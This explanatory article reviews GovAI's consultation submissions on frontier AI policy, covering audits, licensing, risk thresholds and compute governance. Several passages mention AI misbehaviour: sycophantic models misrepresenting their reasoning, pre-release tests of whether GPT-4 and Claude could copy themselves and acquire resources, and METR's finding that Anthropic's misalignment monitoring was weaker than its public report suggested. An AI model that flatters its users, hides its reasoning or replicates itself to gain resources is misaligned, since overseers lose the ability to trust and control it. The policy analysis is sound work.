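# GovAI's consultation responses on frontier AI policy under Markus Anderljung

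## What are these submissions, and who wrote them?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation in Oxford, sent written submissions on AI policy to the US and UK governments. Nearly all of them answered a public consultation, in which a government body publishes a plan or a list of questions and invites comments before it decides. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy at the time, signed nine. They deal mainly with what developers of the most capable AI models should be required to do, and how governments might use computing power ("compute") to oversee them.

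### How a consultation works

US agencies call the invitation a request for comment or a request for information, while the UK often uses the term "call for evidence". On 13 April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, published a request for comment with 34 questions on "AI accountability". The questions covered what developers should evaluate before and after releasing a system, which existing laws might serve as models, and whether the government should require audits or licences.

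Respondents to a consultation don't have to answer every question. GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), submitted on 12 June, is fourteen pages long. Most of it is a free-standing argument about auditing, and only an appendix addresses NTIA's questions by number, covering four of them.

NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), and anyone can read them on Regulations.gov. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, published on 27 March 2024, states that an employee read every comment. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry accounted for 48% of the smaller group, advocacy nonprofits for 37%,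 and academic and other research organisations for 15%, or around 26 comments.

NTIA published its report almost a year after asking its questions. In the meantime, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers in July 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. The report makes recommendations but sets no rules. NTIA also narrowed the subject along the way, leaving copyright largely to other offices and openly downloadable models to a separate request for comment.

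The number of responses to a consultation varies widely. In 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for views on the planned National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public pool of compute and data for researchers. OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023) drew 23 responses between 25 May and 30 June. Heim and Anderljung's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022) is dated 30 June. A response is presumably more likely to be read closely when it is one of 23 than when it is one of 1,447, though that doesn't make its recommendations more likely to be accepted.

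One of the nine, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023), is not strictly a consultation response. Whittlestone and her colleagues wrote it after the review had published its findings, to object to what the review had left out. It belongs with the others because it continues an argument that Heim and Anderljung made in *Future of Compute Review* (2022), which they submitted to the same review while its call for evidence was open.

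### GovAI and its head of policy

GovAI began in 2018 inside the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes two kinds of work: analysis to inform decision-makers, and training people for careers in AI governance.

Answering consultations was a small part of this work. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, Anderljung (2022) argued that the field lacked rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years. The new team would mostly develop policy from a long-run perspective. It would spend some time advising and advocating, but he expected to "lean heavily on other actors for that". Asked that summer whether GovAI would now answer more consultations, he said it had already started and gave three examples: the NAIRR comments, the response to the UK compute review, and comments on a risk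 management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. He thought GovAI would probably reply to the UK's paper on AI regulation too, but expected the team to struggle to build expertise in every area that a decentralised British approach would touch, from finance to data protection. The team seems to have been offering material it already had because governments were asking for it, rather than following a campaign plan.

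Anderljung had earlier been GovAI's deputy director, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. The exact date he became head of policy is not on record, but he held the title by 29 April 2022, when he signed the submission *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022).

He also spent part of that year on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI. 80,000 Hours says the secondment lasted "much of 2022", while Anderljung described it that summer as a few months in the spring, on loan to the Brexit Opportunities Unit with Jonas Schuett. The two men were therefore advising the British government at about the time they sent written comments to an American agency. GovAI's influence on UK policy is hard to trace from consultation responses alone, because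 a secondment usually leaves no public documents.

Anderljung was still head of policy in May 2024. A later GovAI profile, *Markus Anderljung*, lists him as Director of Policy and Research and says he was a vice-chair in the group writing the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. GovAI's 2026 *Team* page lists him as Principal Researcher and John Halstead as Director of Research.

### Executive Order 14110

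The 2024 submissions answer questions that NIST asked because of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave AI-related tasks to several agencies.

The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) supported this threshold because it excluded existing models and would cover the next generation. US developers of these large models had to report the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously. The Commerce Department also had to consult and report on models with open weights, whose learned parameters anyone can download.

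The Executive Order required NIST to write a companion to its risk management framework for generative AI, guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, guidelines for red-teaming, a report on synthetic content, and a plan for international work on standards. NIST asked for public input on these assignments in December 2023, and Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung replied in February 2024 with *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*. After NIST drafted the generative AI companion, Murray, Schuett and colleagues responded in May 2024 with *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*.

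President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. It had been in force for less than fifteen months.

### Foundation, frontier and dual-use models

The submissions use different names for the models they are about, and the names do not cover the same things.

"Foundation model" is the broadest term. NTIA used it for models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks, and Thornton and colleagues used it in much the same way. The definition doesn't depend on whether a model is dangerous, and NTIA's examples include BERT, a 2018 language model that nobody considers a threat to public safety.

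*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), a reply to OSTP, defined "frontier AI models" as highly capable foundation models that could turn out to be dangerous enough to do severe harm to public safety and global security. The word "could" matters because somebody has to judge a model before anyone knows what it can do. Its four authors conceded that binding regulation would need a much more precise definition, and that the set of models at the frontier changes over time.

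The executive order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is applicable in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. Murray and colleagues quote the definition only as far as the range of contexts, omitting the requirement about risky tasks that makes a model "dual-use". The practical difference from "frontier" is the minimum size, so a small model with a dangerous skill might count as a frontier model under the GovAI wording but fall outside the order's definition.

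### The list

The remaining two submissions are comments on US export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the controls in October 2022, and Lennart Heim and Anderljung commented on them in 2023. The public record of that comment is a footnote in the reply to OSTP, which lists a confidential version as available on request. In December 2023 Heim commented on a later version with Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School, without Anderljung.

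| Date | Recipient and subject | Authors, in order | Whose views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2022 | NIST, draft risk management framework | Schuett, Anderljung | Headed "Submission by" GovAI |
| 30 June 2022 | OSTP and NSF, NAIRR interim report | Heim, Anderljung | No disclaimer on GovAI's web page |
| 5 August 2022 | UK Future of Compute Review, call for evidence | Heim, Anderljung | Headed "Response by" GovAI |
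| 2023 | UK government, on the finished compute review | Whittlestone, Avin, Heim, Anderljung, Sastry | Authors' only |
| 2023, by July | BIS, chip export rule | Heim, Anderljung | Not known |
| 12 June 2023 | NTIA, AI accountability | Thornton, Schuett, Anderljung, Heim | Authors' only |
| 7 July 2023 | OSTP, national AI priorities | Schuett, Anderljung, Heim, Seger | Authors' only |
| 15 December 2023 | BIS, access to controlled chips through the cloud | Heim, Egan | Authors' only |
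| February 2024 | NIST, tasks under Executive Order 14110 | Schuett, Koessler, Anderljung | Authors' only |
| May 2024 | NIST, draft profile on generative AI | Murray, Schuett, Manning, Chan, Koessler, Anderljung | Authors' only |

No later GovAI submission is known, but one may exist. Anderljung's GovAI profile lists many papers but no consultation responses from after May 2024, and it is incomplete, since it also omits the May 2024 comments. Consultations continued after that date. In October 2024, Hamza Chaudhry (2024) of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, answered a BIS request about reporting rules for advanced models under the same executive order.

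### Did Anderljung shape them?

It is tempting to write that Anderljung "shaped" GovAI's advice to governments. That he co-wrote it is certain. The stronger word needs some care.

Anderljung is not the first-named author of any of the nine. Schuett comes first on three, Heim on three, and Everett Thornton, Jess Whittlestone and Malcolm Murray on one each. Alphabetical order would have put Anderljung first every time, so the order most likely reflects who did the drafting. Thornton was a summer research fellow when he led the NTIA response, which suggests a junior researcher writing with three more established colleagues. The submissions don't clearly follow the convention, used in some sciences, of listing last the senior author who directed the work. Anderljung is last on both 2024 submissions, but third of four on the NTIA response and second of four on the reply to OSTP.

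Anderljung is the only person who signed all nine submissions, which is unsurprising because the list started from his name. GovAI researchers also made submissions without him, such as the comment by Heim and Egan, and there may be others. Still, Heim specialized in compute and Schuett in risk management, and Anderljung signed submissions on both subjects, much as one would expect of a head of policy.

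The origins of the text are better evidence of Anderljung's role. Much of the NAIRR submission, on which he is second author, also appeared as a GovAI blog post on which he is first of three authors. The reply to OSTP takes its definition of a frontier model from a paper on which he is first of six lead authors. So the order of names on a submission can understate his part in the ideas. It seems fair to say he shaped these two submissions, and his job makes it a reasonable guess that he shaped the rest, but the title pages do not record who contributed what.

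The 2022 submissions went out in GovAI's name. GovAI still presents the UK compute response as its own, and its web page for the NAIRR comments, *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*, carries no disclaimer. From 2023, the submissions usually carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and "do not represent the views of GovAI". For the NTIA response, the disclaimer appears on GovAI's web page, *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, but not in the document itself. The reply to OSTP has a subtitle calling it a response "by the Centre for the Governance of AI", but also a disclaimer at the foot of the same page.

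The disclaimer matters most for the joint letter on the UK compute review, because one signatory, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI. His signature did not commit the company to licences for large training runs. Government officials may give such disclaimers less attention. NIST filed the February 2024 response under the name "GovAI", as the link in Murray and colleagues shows.

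## What did they ask governments to require of frontier AI developers?

The responses made much the same recommendations each time: developers should test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the results, and hold a model back if the risk is too high. In the summer of 2023, the responses to NTIA and OSTP said that several of these practices should become legal duties. The responses to NIST recommended similar practices as guidance, because NIST writes voluntary frameworks and can't compel companies to follow them. The softer wording in the NIST submissions is therefore weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

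### What an audit should test

Thornton and colleagues started from a practical problem. In June 2023 few independent people could audit a foundation model, those few often lacked access, and the field had no established criteria for a model to meet. They proposed three criteria to go with familiar ones such as fairness and accuracy:

- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at manipulating people
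- alignment, meaning whether a model does what its user or developer intends, and how well the developer's guardrails hold
- truthfulness, meaning how prone a model is to state falsehoods or misrepresent its own reasoning and knowledge

The last two overlap. A sycophantic model, one of their examples, would fail on both because it learns to give answers its developer likes even when it could give truer ones.

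They also distinguished three kinds of test, and the choice depends on how much the auditor knows beforehand. If a good benchmark exists, the auditor runs it. If not, the auditor tries to provoke the harmful behaviour, as the Alignment Research Center did before the release of GPT-4 and Claude when it tested whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. A failed attempt is some evidence of safety, but the behaviour might still appear under a prompt that nobody tried. If the auditor doesn't know what to look for, the only option is exploratory research, for instance into the network's internal workings.

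Thornton and colleagues wanted audits before and during training, before release, and afterwards. They thought the audit just before release mattered most, because by then a model's abilities are fairly clear and the developer can still delay. They also thought a released model should be audited again if its abilities jump, for example when someone connects it to new software tools.

### Who should do the auditing

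Thornton and colleagues wanted AI companies to share control with a third party over when an audit happens, who carries it out, what it covers, what the auditor may see, and whether the results are made public. They also worried that audits would turn into box-ticking, and suggested that several auditors examine the same company and compare findings. They cited the precedent of France, where listed companies must have two audit firms, which submit a joint report and point out where they disagree.

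The comparison with France is imperfect because financial auditors check accounts against settled accounting rules, while two AI auditors in 2023 might have disagreed only because they had tried different prompts. Even that would have been useful to know.

The authors proposed a secure "research API", an interface through which approved outsiders could study a model while the developer kept control of it. Access would be tiered by trust. Some researchers would be able to see the model's architecture and training data, compare versions, and fine-tune the model (train it further to see how its behaviour changes).

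These ideas grew into *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), with Anderljung as first author. Its ASPIRE framework has six requirements for outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Schuett and colleagues repeated all six to NIST in February 2024 and asked for standards on how to achieve them. Resources are the clearest addition since the NTIA response, and an awkward one, because whoever pays an auditor gains some hold over the auditor.

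In May 2024, Murray and colleagues again argued that third parties should review a developer's risk management as a whole. NIST's draft profile on generative AI had mentioned independent external audits only as one form of "structured public feedback".

### "Immediately" and "soon"

Thornton and colleagues sorted their requests to government into two lists.

| Immediately | Soon |
|---|---|
| Support standards for foundation models | Require third-party audits of models and of developers' governance, before and after release |
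| Support a secure research API and connect it to the NAIRR | Ensure that risk assessments inform release decisions |
| Fund tools that give outsiders access while protecting secrets | Have authority to prevent the release, or pause the training, of sufficiently harmful models |
| Where the law requires audits, ensure that auditors are highly independent | Require minimum cybersecurity, to reduce the risk of leaks and theft |
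| Build regulatory capacity through information-sharing by frontier developers | |

The order makes sense, because requiring developers to hire an auditor achieves little while hardly anyone can do the job. But the authors didn't give a date for "soon" or say how a government could tell that the auditing profession was ready.

NTIA was receptive to the general idea. Its head, Alan Davidson, expected audits to have a role in AI as they do in finance, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*. The agency's March 2024 report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems where needed. NTIA received many comments, so the overlap doesn't show that this submission persuaded anyone.

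### How much can the 98% figure bear?

Thornton and colleagues supported mandatory audits by citing a survey in which 98% of AI governance experts favoured third-party model audits. For that survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, GovAI researchers Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They used the term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one experts replied (55.4%), and all but one agreed, somewhat or strongly, that labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models.

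Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, though some may be counted twice because they could pick more than one sector. The NTIA response describes the survey as covering AI companies, academia and government, but no respondent reported working in government. The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. They also suspected that the abstract wording, which left open what an audit would involve, had increased agreement.

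A more serious problem is that the survey was about what labs should do, but Thornton and colleagues cited the figure in a recommendation about what government should require. Their recommendation also covered audits of a company's governance, which respondents rated lower than model audits (averages of 1.3 and 1.8, on a scale from −2 to 2).

Support was weaker for statements that involved government. Registering large training runs with a government body averaged 1.1, and notifying a government body before deployment averaged 0.9. On notification, lab staff averaged about 0.5 and academics about 1.5, though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Lab staff gave higher ratings than academics across the whole list, so their lower score on notification wasn't due to a general dislike of safety practices.

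The 98% is decent evidence that specialists in this small field, including many inside the labs, considered outside audits good practice in 2023, but it doesn't show how many of them wanted a law requiring them.

### Stopping a model and licensing one

Schuett and colleagues were more careful in their reply to OSTP a few weeks later. They wrote that deploying frontier models, and perhaps even developing them, "may require a license" in the future. They called licensing promising but were unsure whether the next generation of models would warrant it, and thought lighter duties might be enough. They worried about both stifling innovation and falling behind the technology.

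This caution about licensing is compatible with the earlier request for authority to stop a model. Under a licensing regime, a developer has to wait for permission, whereas under a stop power it can go ahead until an official steps in. But a stop power depends on the regulator finding out in time. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to have more visibility into frontier development through disclosure, monitoring, whistleblower protections and the reporting of large training runs.

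They listed five duties that seemed particularly important for frontier developers:

1. Assess risks thoroughly, using tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and of how controllable it is.
2. Bring in external experts to scrutinise the model.
3. Follow shared guidelines on how to deploy a model, given its assessed risk.
4. Monitor new information about the model after release, and respond to it.
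5. Comply with cybersecurity standards.

The first four of the five duties come almost word for word from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month. The reply to OSTP has one slightly softer phrase, "shared guidelines" for deployment, where the paper has "standardized protocols". The paper also lists stricter standards that frontier models seem likely to need. One of these, avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next, is not among the five duties. It also drew the most disagreement in the expert survey, at 16.2%.

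In their paper, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a government could enforce requirements by empowering a supervisory authority to identify and punish violations, or by licensing deployment and possibly development. They were confident that self-regulation would not be enough, but much less sure what should replace it. The recommendations in the reply to OSTP are about as strong as the paper's. The response to NTIA goes further, with an explicit request for the authority to halt deployment and training.

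### Fixed rules and estimates of risk

By early 2024 some developers had written their own rules for when to stop. Anthropic's policy specified test results that would require it to have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying a model further. OpenAI's policy allowed it to deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or below. Schuett and colleagues told NIST that such policies were insufficient as they stood but a step in the right direction. The rules set clear limits in advance and concern things a developer can control.

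A company can follow its rules perfectly and still not know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The rules also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write a test for, and they offer little help in deciding where to spend a limited safety budget. For these reasons, the authors wanted developers to estimate risk as well. Developers would put numbers, or at least ranges, on how likely a release is to contribute to a biological or cyber attack, how bad the result would be, and contributing factors such as the chance that someone steals the model. Nuclear regulation already combines the two approaches. Operators follow a long list of specific rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year.

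As an example of a risk threshold, Schuett and colleagues suggested that a developer could promise to deploy a model only if it raises the chance of a biological attack on US soil "by no more than .1%". They gave no baseline and didn't say whether they meant percentage points or a relative increase.

- If the limit is relative, the chance may rise to 1% × 1.001 = 1.001%.
- If the limit is in percentage points, the chance may rise to 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%.

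From a baseline of 1%, a limit of 0.1 percentage points allows a hundred times as much added risk as a relative limit of 0.1%. The gap grows as the baseline shrinks. From a baseline of 0.01%, the relative limit permits a rise to 0.01001%, while the percentage-point limit permits a rise to 0.11%, eleven times the original risk.

The figure in the example is probably in percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should express an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Even so, the example has no time period and covers only one model from one developer. If ten models each added 0.1 points and the risks simply added up, a 1% baseline would double without anyone breaking a promise. Koessler and colleagues recognise part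 of this problem. They say it is unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and they warn that a company allowed to count its rivals' expected models in the baseline might behave recklessly because it expects its rivals to.

The same paper is more cautious than the February submission about how to use thresholds. Schuett and colleagues had wanted risk estimates to inform decisions directly, and their example strictly rules out deployment if estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Four months later, Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, because AI risk estimates are still too unreliable. There is little data on past incidents, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

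Under their preferred method, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model could lead to harm and works out what level of ability would push the risk over that limit. That level becomes a capability threshold, which the company can test for much more reliably than it can estimate risk. Developers still have a lot of discretion. A company might find that a capability threshold allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the benefits are large or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. As one partial remedy, the paper suggests requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator when it crosses a risk threshold, and possibly giving that body a right of veto.

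Murray and colleagues asked NIST to give both kinds of threshold more prominence. They wanted developers to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development and deployment, and to adopt a safety policy for catastrophic risks that commits them to pausing if safeguards fall short.

### Which risks NIST should list

The concern with rare disasters goes back to the first submission, in April 2022, when Schuett and Anderljung told NIST that its draft risk management framework paid too little attention to unlikely but catastrophic events. They asked NIST to restore a passage on such risks from its earlier concept paper. They also wanted the framework to cover deliberate misuse and to include a principle of aligning AI with human values and intentions, though they thought organisations would in practice find it easier to align a system with its users' or operators' intentions than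 with human values in general. To discourage superficial compliance, they recommended having an internal audit team check whether the framework was working.

NIST's final framework, published in January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This is close to what the two authors wanted, although the framework is voluntary.

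In May 2024 Murray and colleagues proposed adding six risks to the twelve in NIST's draft profile on generative AI: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. An example of collective failure is many employers screening applicants with the same biased model, so that the people it disfavours lose out at all of them, which is worse than one biased employer. The list is broader than the focus of *Frontier AI Regulation* on severe threats to public safety, since it includes job losses. Murray and colleagues advised NIST to consider reducing the overlap between its categories, but their own also overlap somewhat. Their entry on persuasion and deception mentions both election tampering and losing control of AI systems, which they list separately.

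NIST published the final profile in July 2024. It still has twelve risk categories, and none of the six became a category of its own, though "information integrity" partly overlaps with election interference. The final profile recommends a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, which is weaker than a commitment to pause at a threshold set in advance.

### Would audits just slow companies down?

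Some people who wrote to NTIA didn't think AI needed new forms of accountability. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Chilson and Rinehart argued that markets already hold software to account highly effectively. A related objection is that audits divert money and skilled staff from innovation. That cost could be worst for small companies, which can't spread it over many customers.

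Thornton and colleagues argued that a company's interests don't always match the public's, and that suing an AI company can be difficult because many potential victims would struggle to establish legal standing. They also argued that market pressure discourages products that fail their buyers more than products that help a buyer harm somebody else. They thought the risk level assigned to a system should depend partly on its capabilities and on how many people it affects, so that a modest system built by academics would face less scrutiny than a large one from a big technology company. Murray and colleagues also had some sympathy for overburdened developers. They complained that NIST's draft labelled several hundred actions "foundational", and they asked for a shorter core list.

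Thornton and colleagues didn't estimate what an audit would cost or how long it would delay a release, so their reply is a stronger response to the claim that markets are enough than to the worry about resources.

### What is binding in 2026

Several of the duties are now law, mostly outside the United States. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model already on the market. This is part of the power to stop developers that Thornton and colleagues wanted, but it does not extend to pausing a training run. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents since January 2026, but it does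 not generally require third-party audits.

Murray and colleagues cited Anthropic's policy as one model for what NIST should recommend. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a public statement that November, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

Outside review has worked better, though a review in October 2026 also showed its limits. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also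 saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the published report would have missed this, which supports Thornton and colleagues' argument about access.

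## What did they propose for computing power?

To stop a dangerous training run, a government has to know it is happening. GovAI's researchers thought monitoring compute was a good way to find out, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than data and algorithms. In 2022 they proposed conditions only on compute that governments would provide to researchers. By the summer of 2023 they also wanted obligations for companies that buy, rent out or use large amounts of compute.

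### Giving academics models as well as chips

The planned US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was a response to a growing gap between universities and private labs. Heim and Anderljung told the US government that the compute used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months since 2012. They thought academics would need access to large models that others had already trained, in addition to chips or credits to rent chips.

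Their case rested partly on cost. Google's PaLM language model had cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of compute. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, the blog post behind the submission, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane calculated that giving each of an estimated 19,000 AI PhD students in the US $500, five times the budget of the GPT-3 study, would cost $9.5 million. That was about the price of training one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher.

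Academics would use these models through an API, much like the research API that GovAI researchers later proposed for auditors. The model's host can watch for misuse and block some requests, which is nearly impossible once people have downloaded a model. Researchers lose some freedom this way, but Anderljung and colleagues thought a good API could restore much of it by letting researchers fine-tune a model and study its inner workings remotely.

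Heim and Anderljung wanted the NAIRR to build such an interface and let researchers spend their compute budgets on models hosted elsewhere. They expected that the hardest part would be persuading companies to join, and suggested paying them and protecting their secrets with strong cybersecurity. The NAIRR could start with models built by academics, who have less reason to keep them private.

### More review for larger requests

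The submission also proposed, unlike the blog post, that the NAIRR review projects more strictly the more compute they requested. A small project might only have to describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. A very large one might have to follow NIST's risk management framework and undergo a longer review and external audits or red-teaming.

Heim and Anderljung suggested sorting projects into tiers by compute rather than by purpose, because purpose can be a poor guide to risk. Someone could use a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances, and nobody can list in advance everything a general model will do. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute is easy to count, whereas data quality has no agreed measure. They suggested setting the tiers at a fraction of the compute used to train the leading models, with different levels for different fields.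 The tiers would presumably rise as the leading models used more compute.

Others besides GovAI suggested tiers. *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report*, by Ho and King at Stanford (2022), recommended a tiered model for reviewing proposals and their ethics. Heim and Anderljung cited an earlier Stanford white paper that had suggested tiered access to datasets. If the NAIRR adopted tiers, that would therefore be weak evidence of GovAI's influence.

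In August 2022 Heim and Anderljung repeated both proposals in their evidence to the UK's Future of Compute Review. They also asked whether the government should give researchers compute at all, or just money, which they could also spend on staff or data. A central buyer might negotiate better prices, and universities' purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy. Even a free model can be expensive to study. BLOOM, an openly released language model, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable machine had cost over $199,000 when it first went on sale.

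### From public grants to private companies

The UK review's final report gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and made no recommendations about them. Whittlestone and colleagues called this a missed opportunity. The signatories were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Heim and Anderljung of GovAI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They offered four ideas for the government to explore:

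1. Researchers who want more compute from the planned UK AI Research Resource would have to show that they use it responsibly, or accept outside review.
2. AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary pilot could come first.
3. Compute providers would run "Know Your Customer" (KYC) checks on customers who use very large amounts for AI development, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. A provider might consult blacklists, or investigate whether its compute could aid human rights abuses.
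4. The UK resource would give academics API access to frontier models as well as compute.

GovAI's 2022 evidence already included the ideas about tiered review and API access. On reporting, the signatories referred readers to separate evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so GovAI was not the only source of that proposal and may not have been the first.

A public body can attach conditions to compute that it gives away, but reporting and KYC also need a different kind of authority. It generally takes legal powers to make a company report a training run that the company paid for itself. In August 2022, Heim and Anderljung expected regulatory burdens to start scaling with capabilities "in coming decades". Within a year, after the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, they and their co-signatories wanted the UK to act immediately.

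In their July 2023 response to the White House, Schuett and colleagues firmly recommended reporting and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They said frontier developers "should be required" to report large training runs. As a first step, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could voluntarily share information about their compute use and the results of capability tests. Shortly before a release, a developer could also give a government body direct access to the model.

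The KYC duty would apply to very large purchases from US cloud providers, and from other providers whose chips contain US technology. Providers might begin with unintrusive checks for suspicious activity, such as unusually large transfers of data to China. The authors also extended the idea of tiers from publicly funded research to companies, under the slogan "more compute, more responsibility".

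### Finding smuggled chips

Schuett and colleagues also wanted a larger budget and better enforcement tools for BIS, the export-control agency. They were particularly concerned about smugglers, and suggested a chip registry with random checks on where the chips end up.

Random checks can detect missing chips without inspecting every chip. If 5% of a buyer's registered chips have gone missing and an inspector asks to see 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This only works if the registry is complete, since an inspector won't ask for a chip that nobody recorded.

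The registry proposal cites Heim and Anderljung's 2023 comment on the October 2022 chip rule, so the comment probably discussed something similar. The comment also has a confidential version, so the public record of their advice is incomplete. BIS revised the controls later that year in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but it is hard to judge how much the revision overlaps with their advice.

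### What the 2024 paper admitted

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Anderljung was one of the paper's eight primary authors. Like the reply to the White House, it describes using compute to see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. It also explores much more intrusive mechanisms, including chips that someone could disable remotely and training runs that require several parties' consent. The authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable and did not prescribe any.

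Sastry and colleagues discussed the drawbacks more openly than the submissions had. A central record of who is using compute would attract spies and thieves. Governments could abuse their control over chips, and powerful companies could try to use that control for their own benefit. Export controls encourage smuggling and give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. The compute section of the reply to the White House mentions smuggling only as a reason for stronger enforcement and leaves out the other drawbacks.

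To limit the harm, Sastry and colleagues wanted to leave consumer hardware and ordinary chips alone. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also wrote that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, more than any university lab or start-up could afford. They assumed $5.60 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. On those assumptions the run would actually cost about $520 million, which puts it even further out of their reach. The $100 million figure is closer to the cost of training GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

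### Is compute becoming a worse guide to capability?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a threshold at 10²⁶ will miss it tomorrow. The time before the same capability needs only 10²⁵ operations is ln 10 ÷ ln *g*, where *g* is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. The result is sensitive to the rate:

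| Improvement in training efficiency | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 3.3 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years |
| 10 times a year | 1 year |

Sastry and colleagues accepted that efficiency gains make any given level of capability harder to govern through compute, but replied that frontier models need more compute over time, even as matching an older model takes less. If efficiency doubles every year and the largest training runs double in size every six months, then after 3.3 years a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵, while the largest runs have grown from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. As long as larger runs keep producing more capable models, only a few developers can afford runs of that size, and a regulator can find them.

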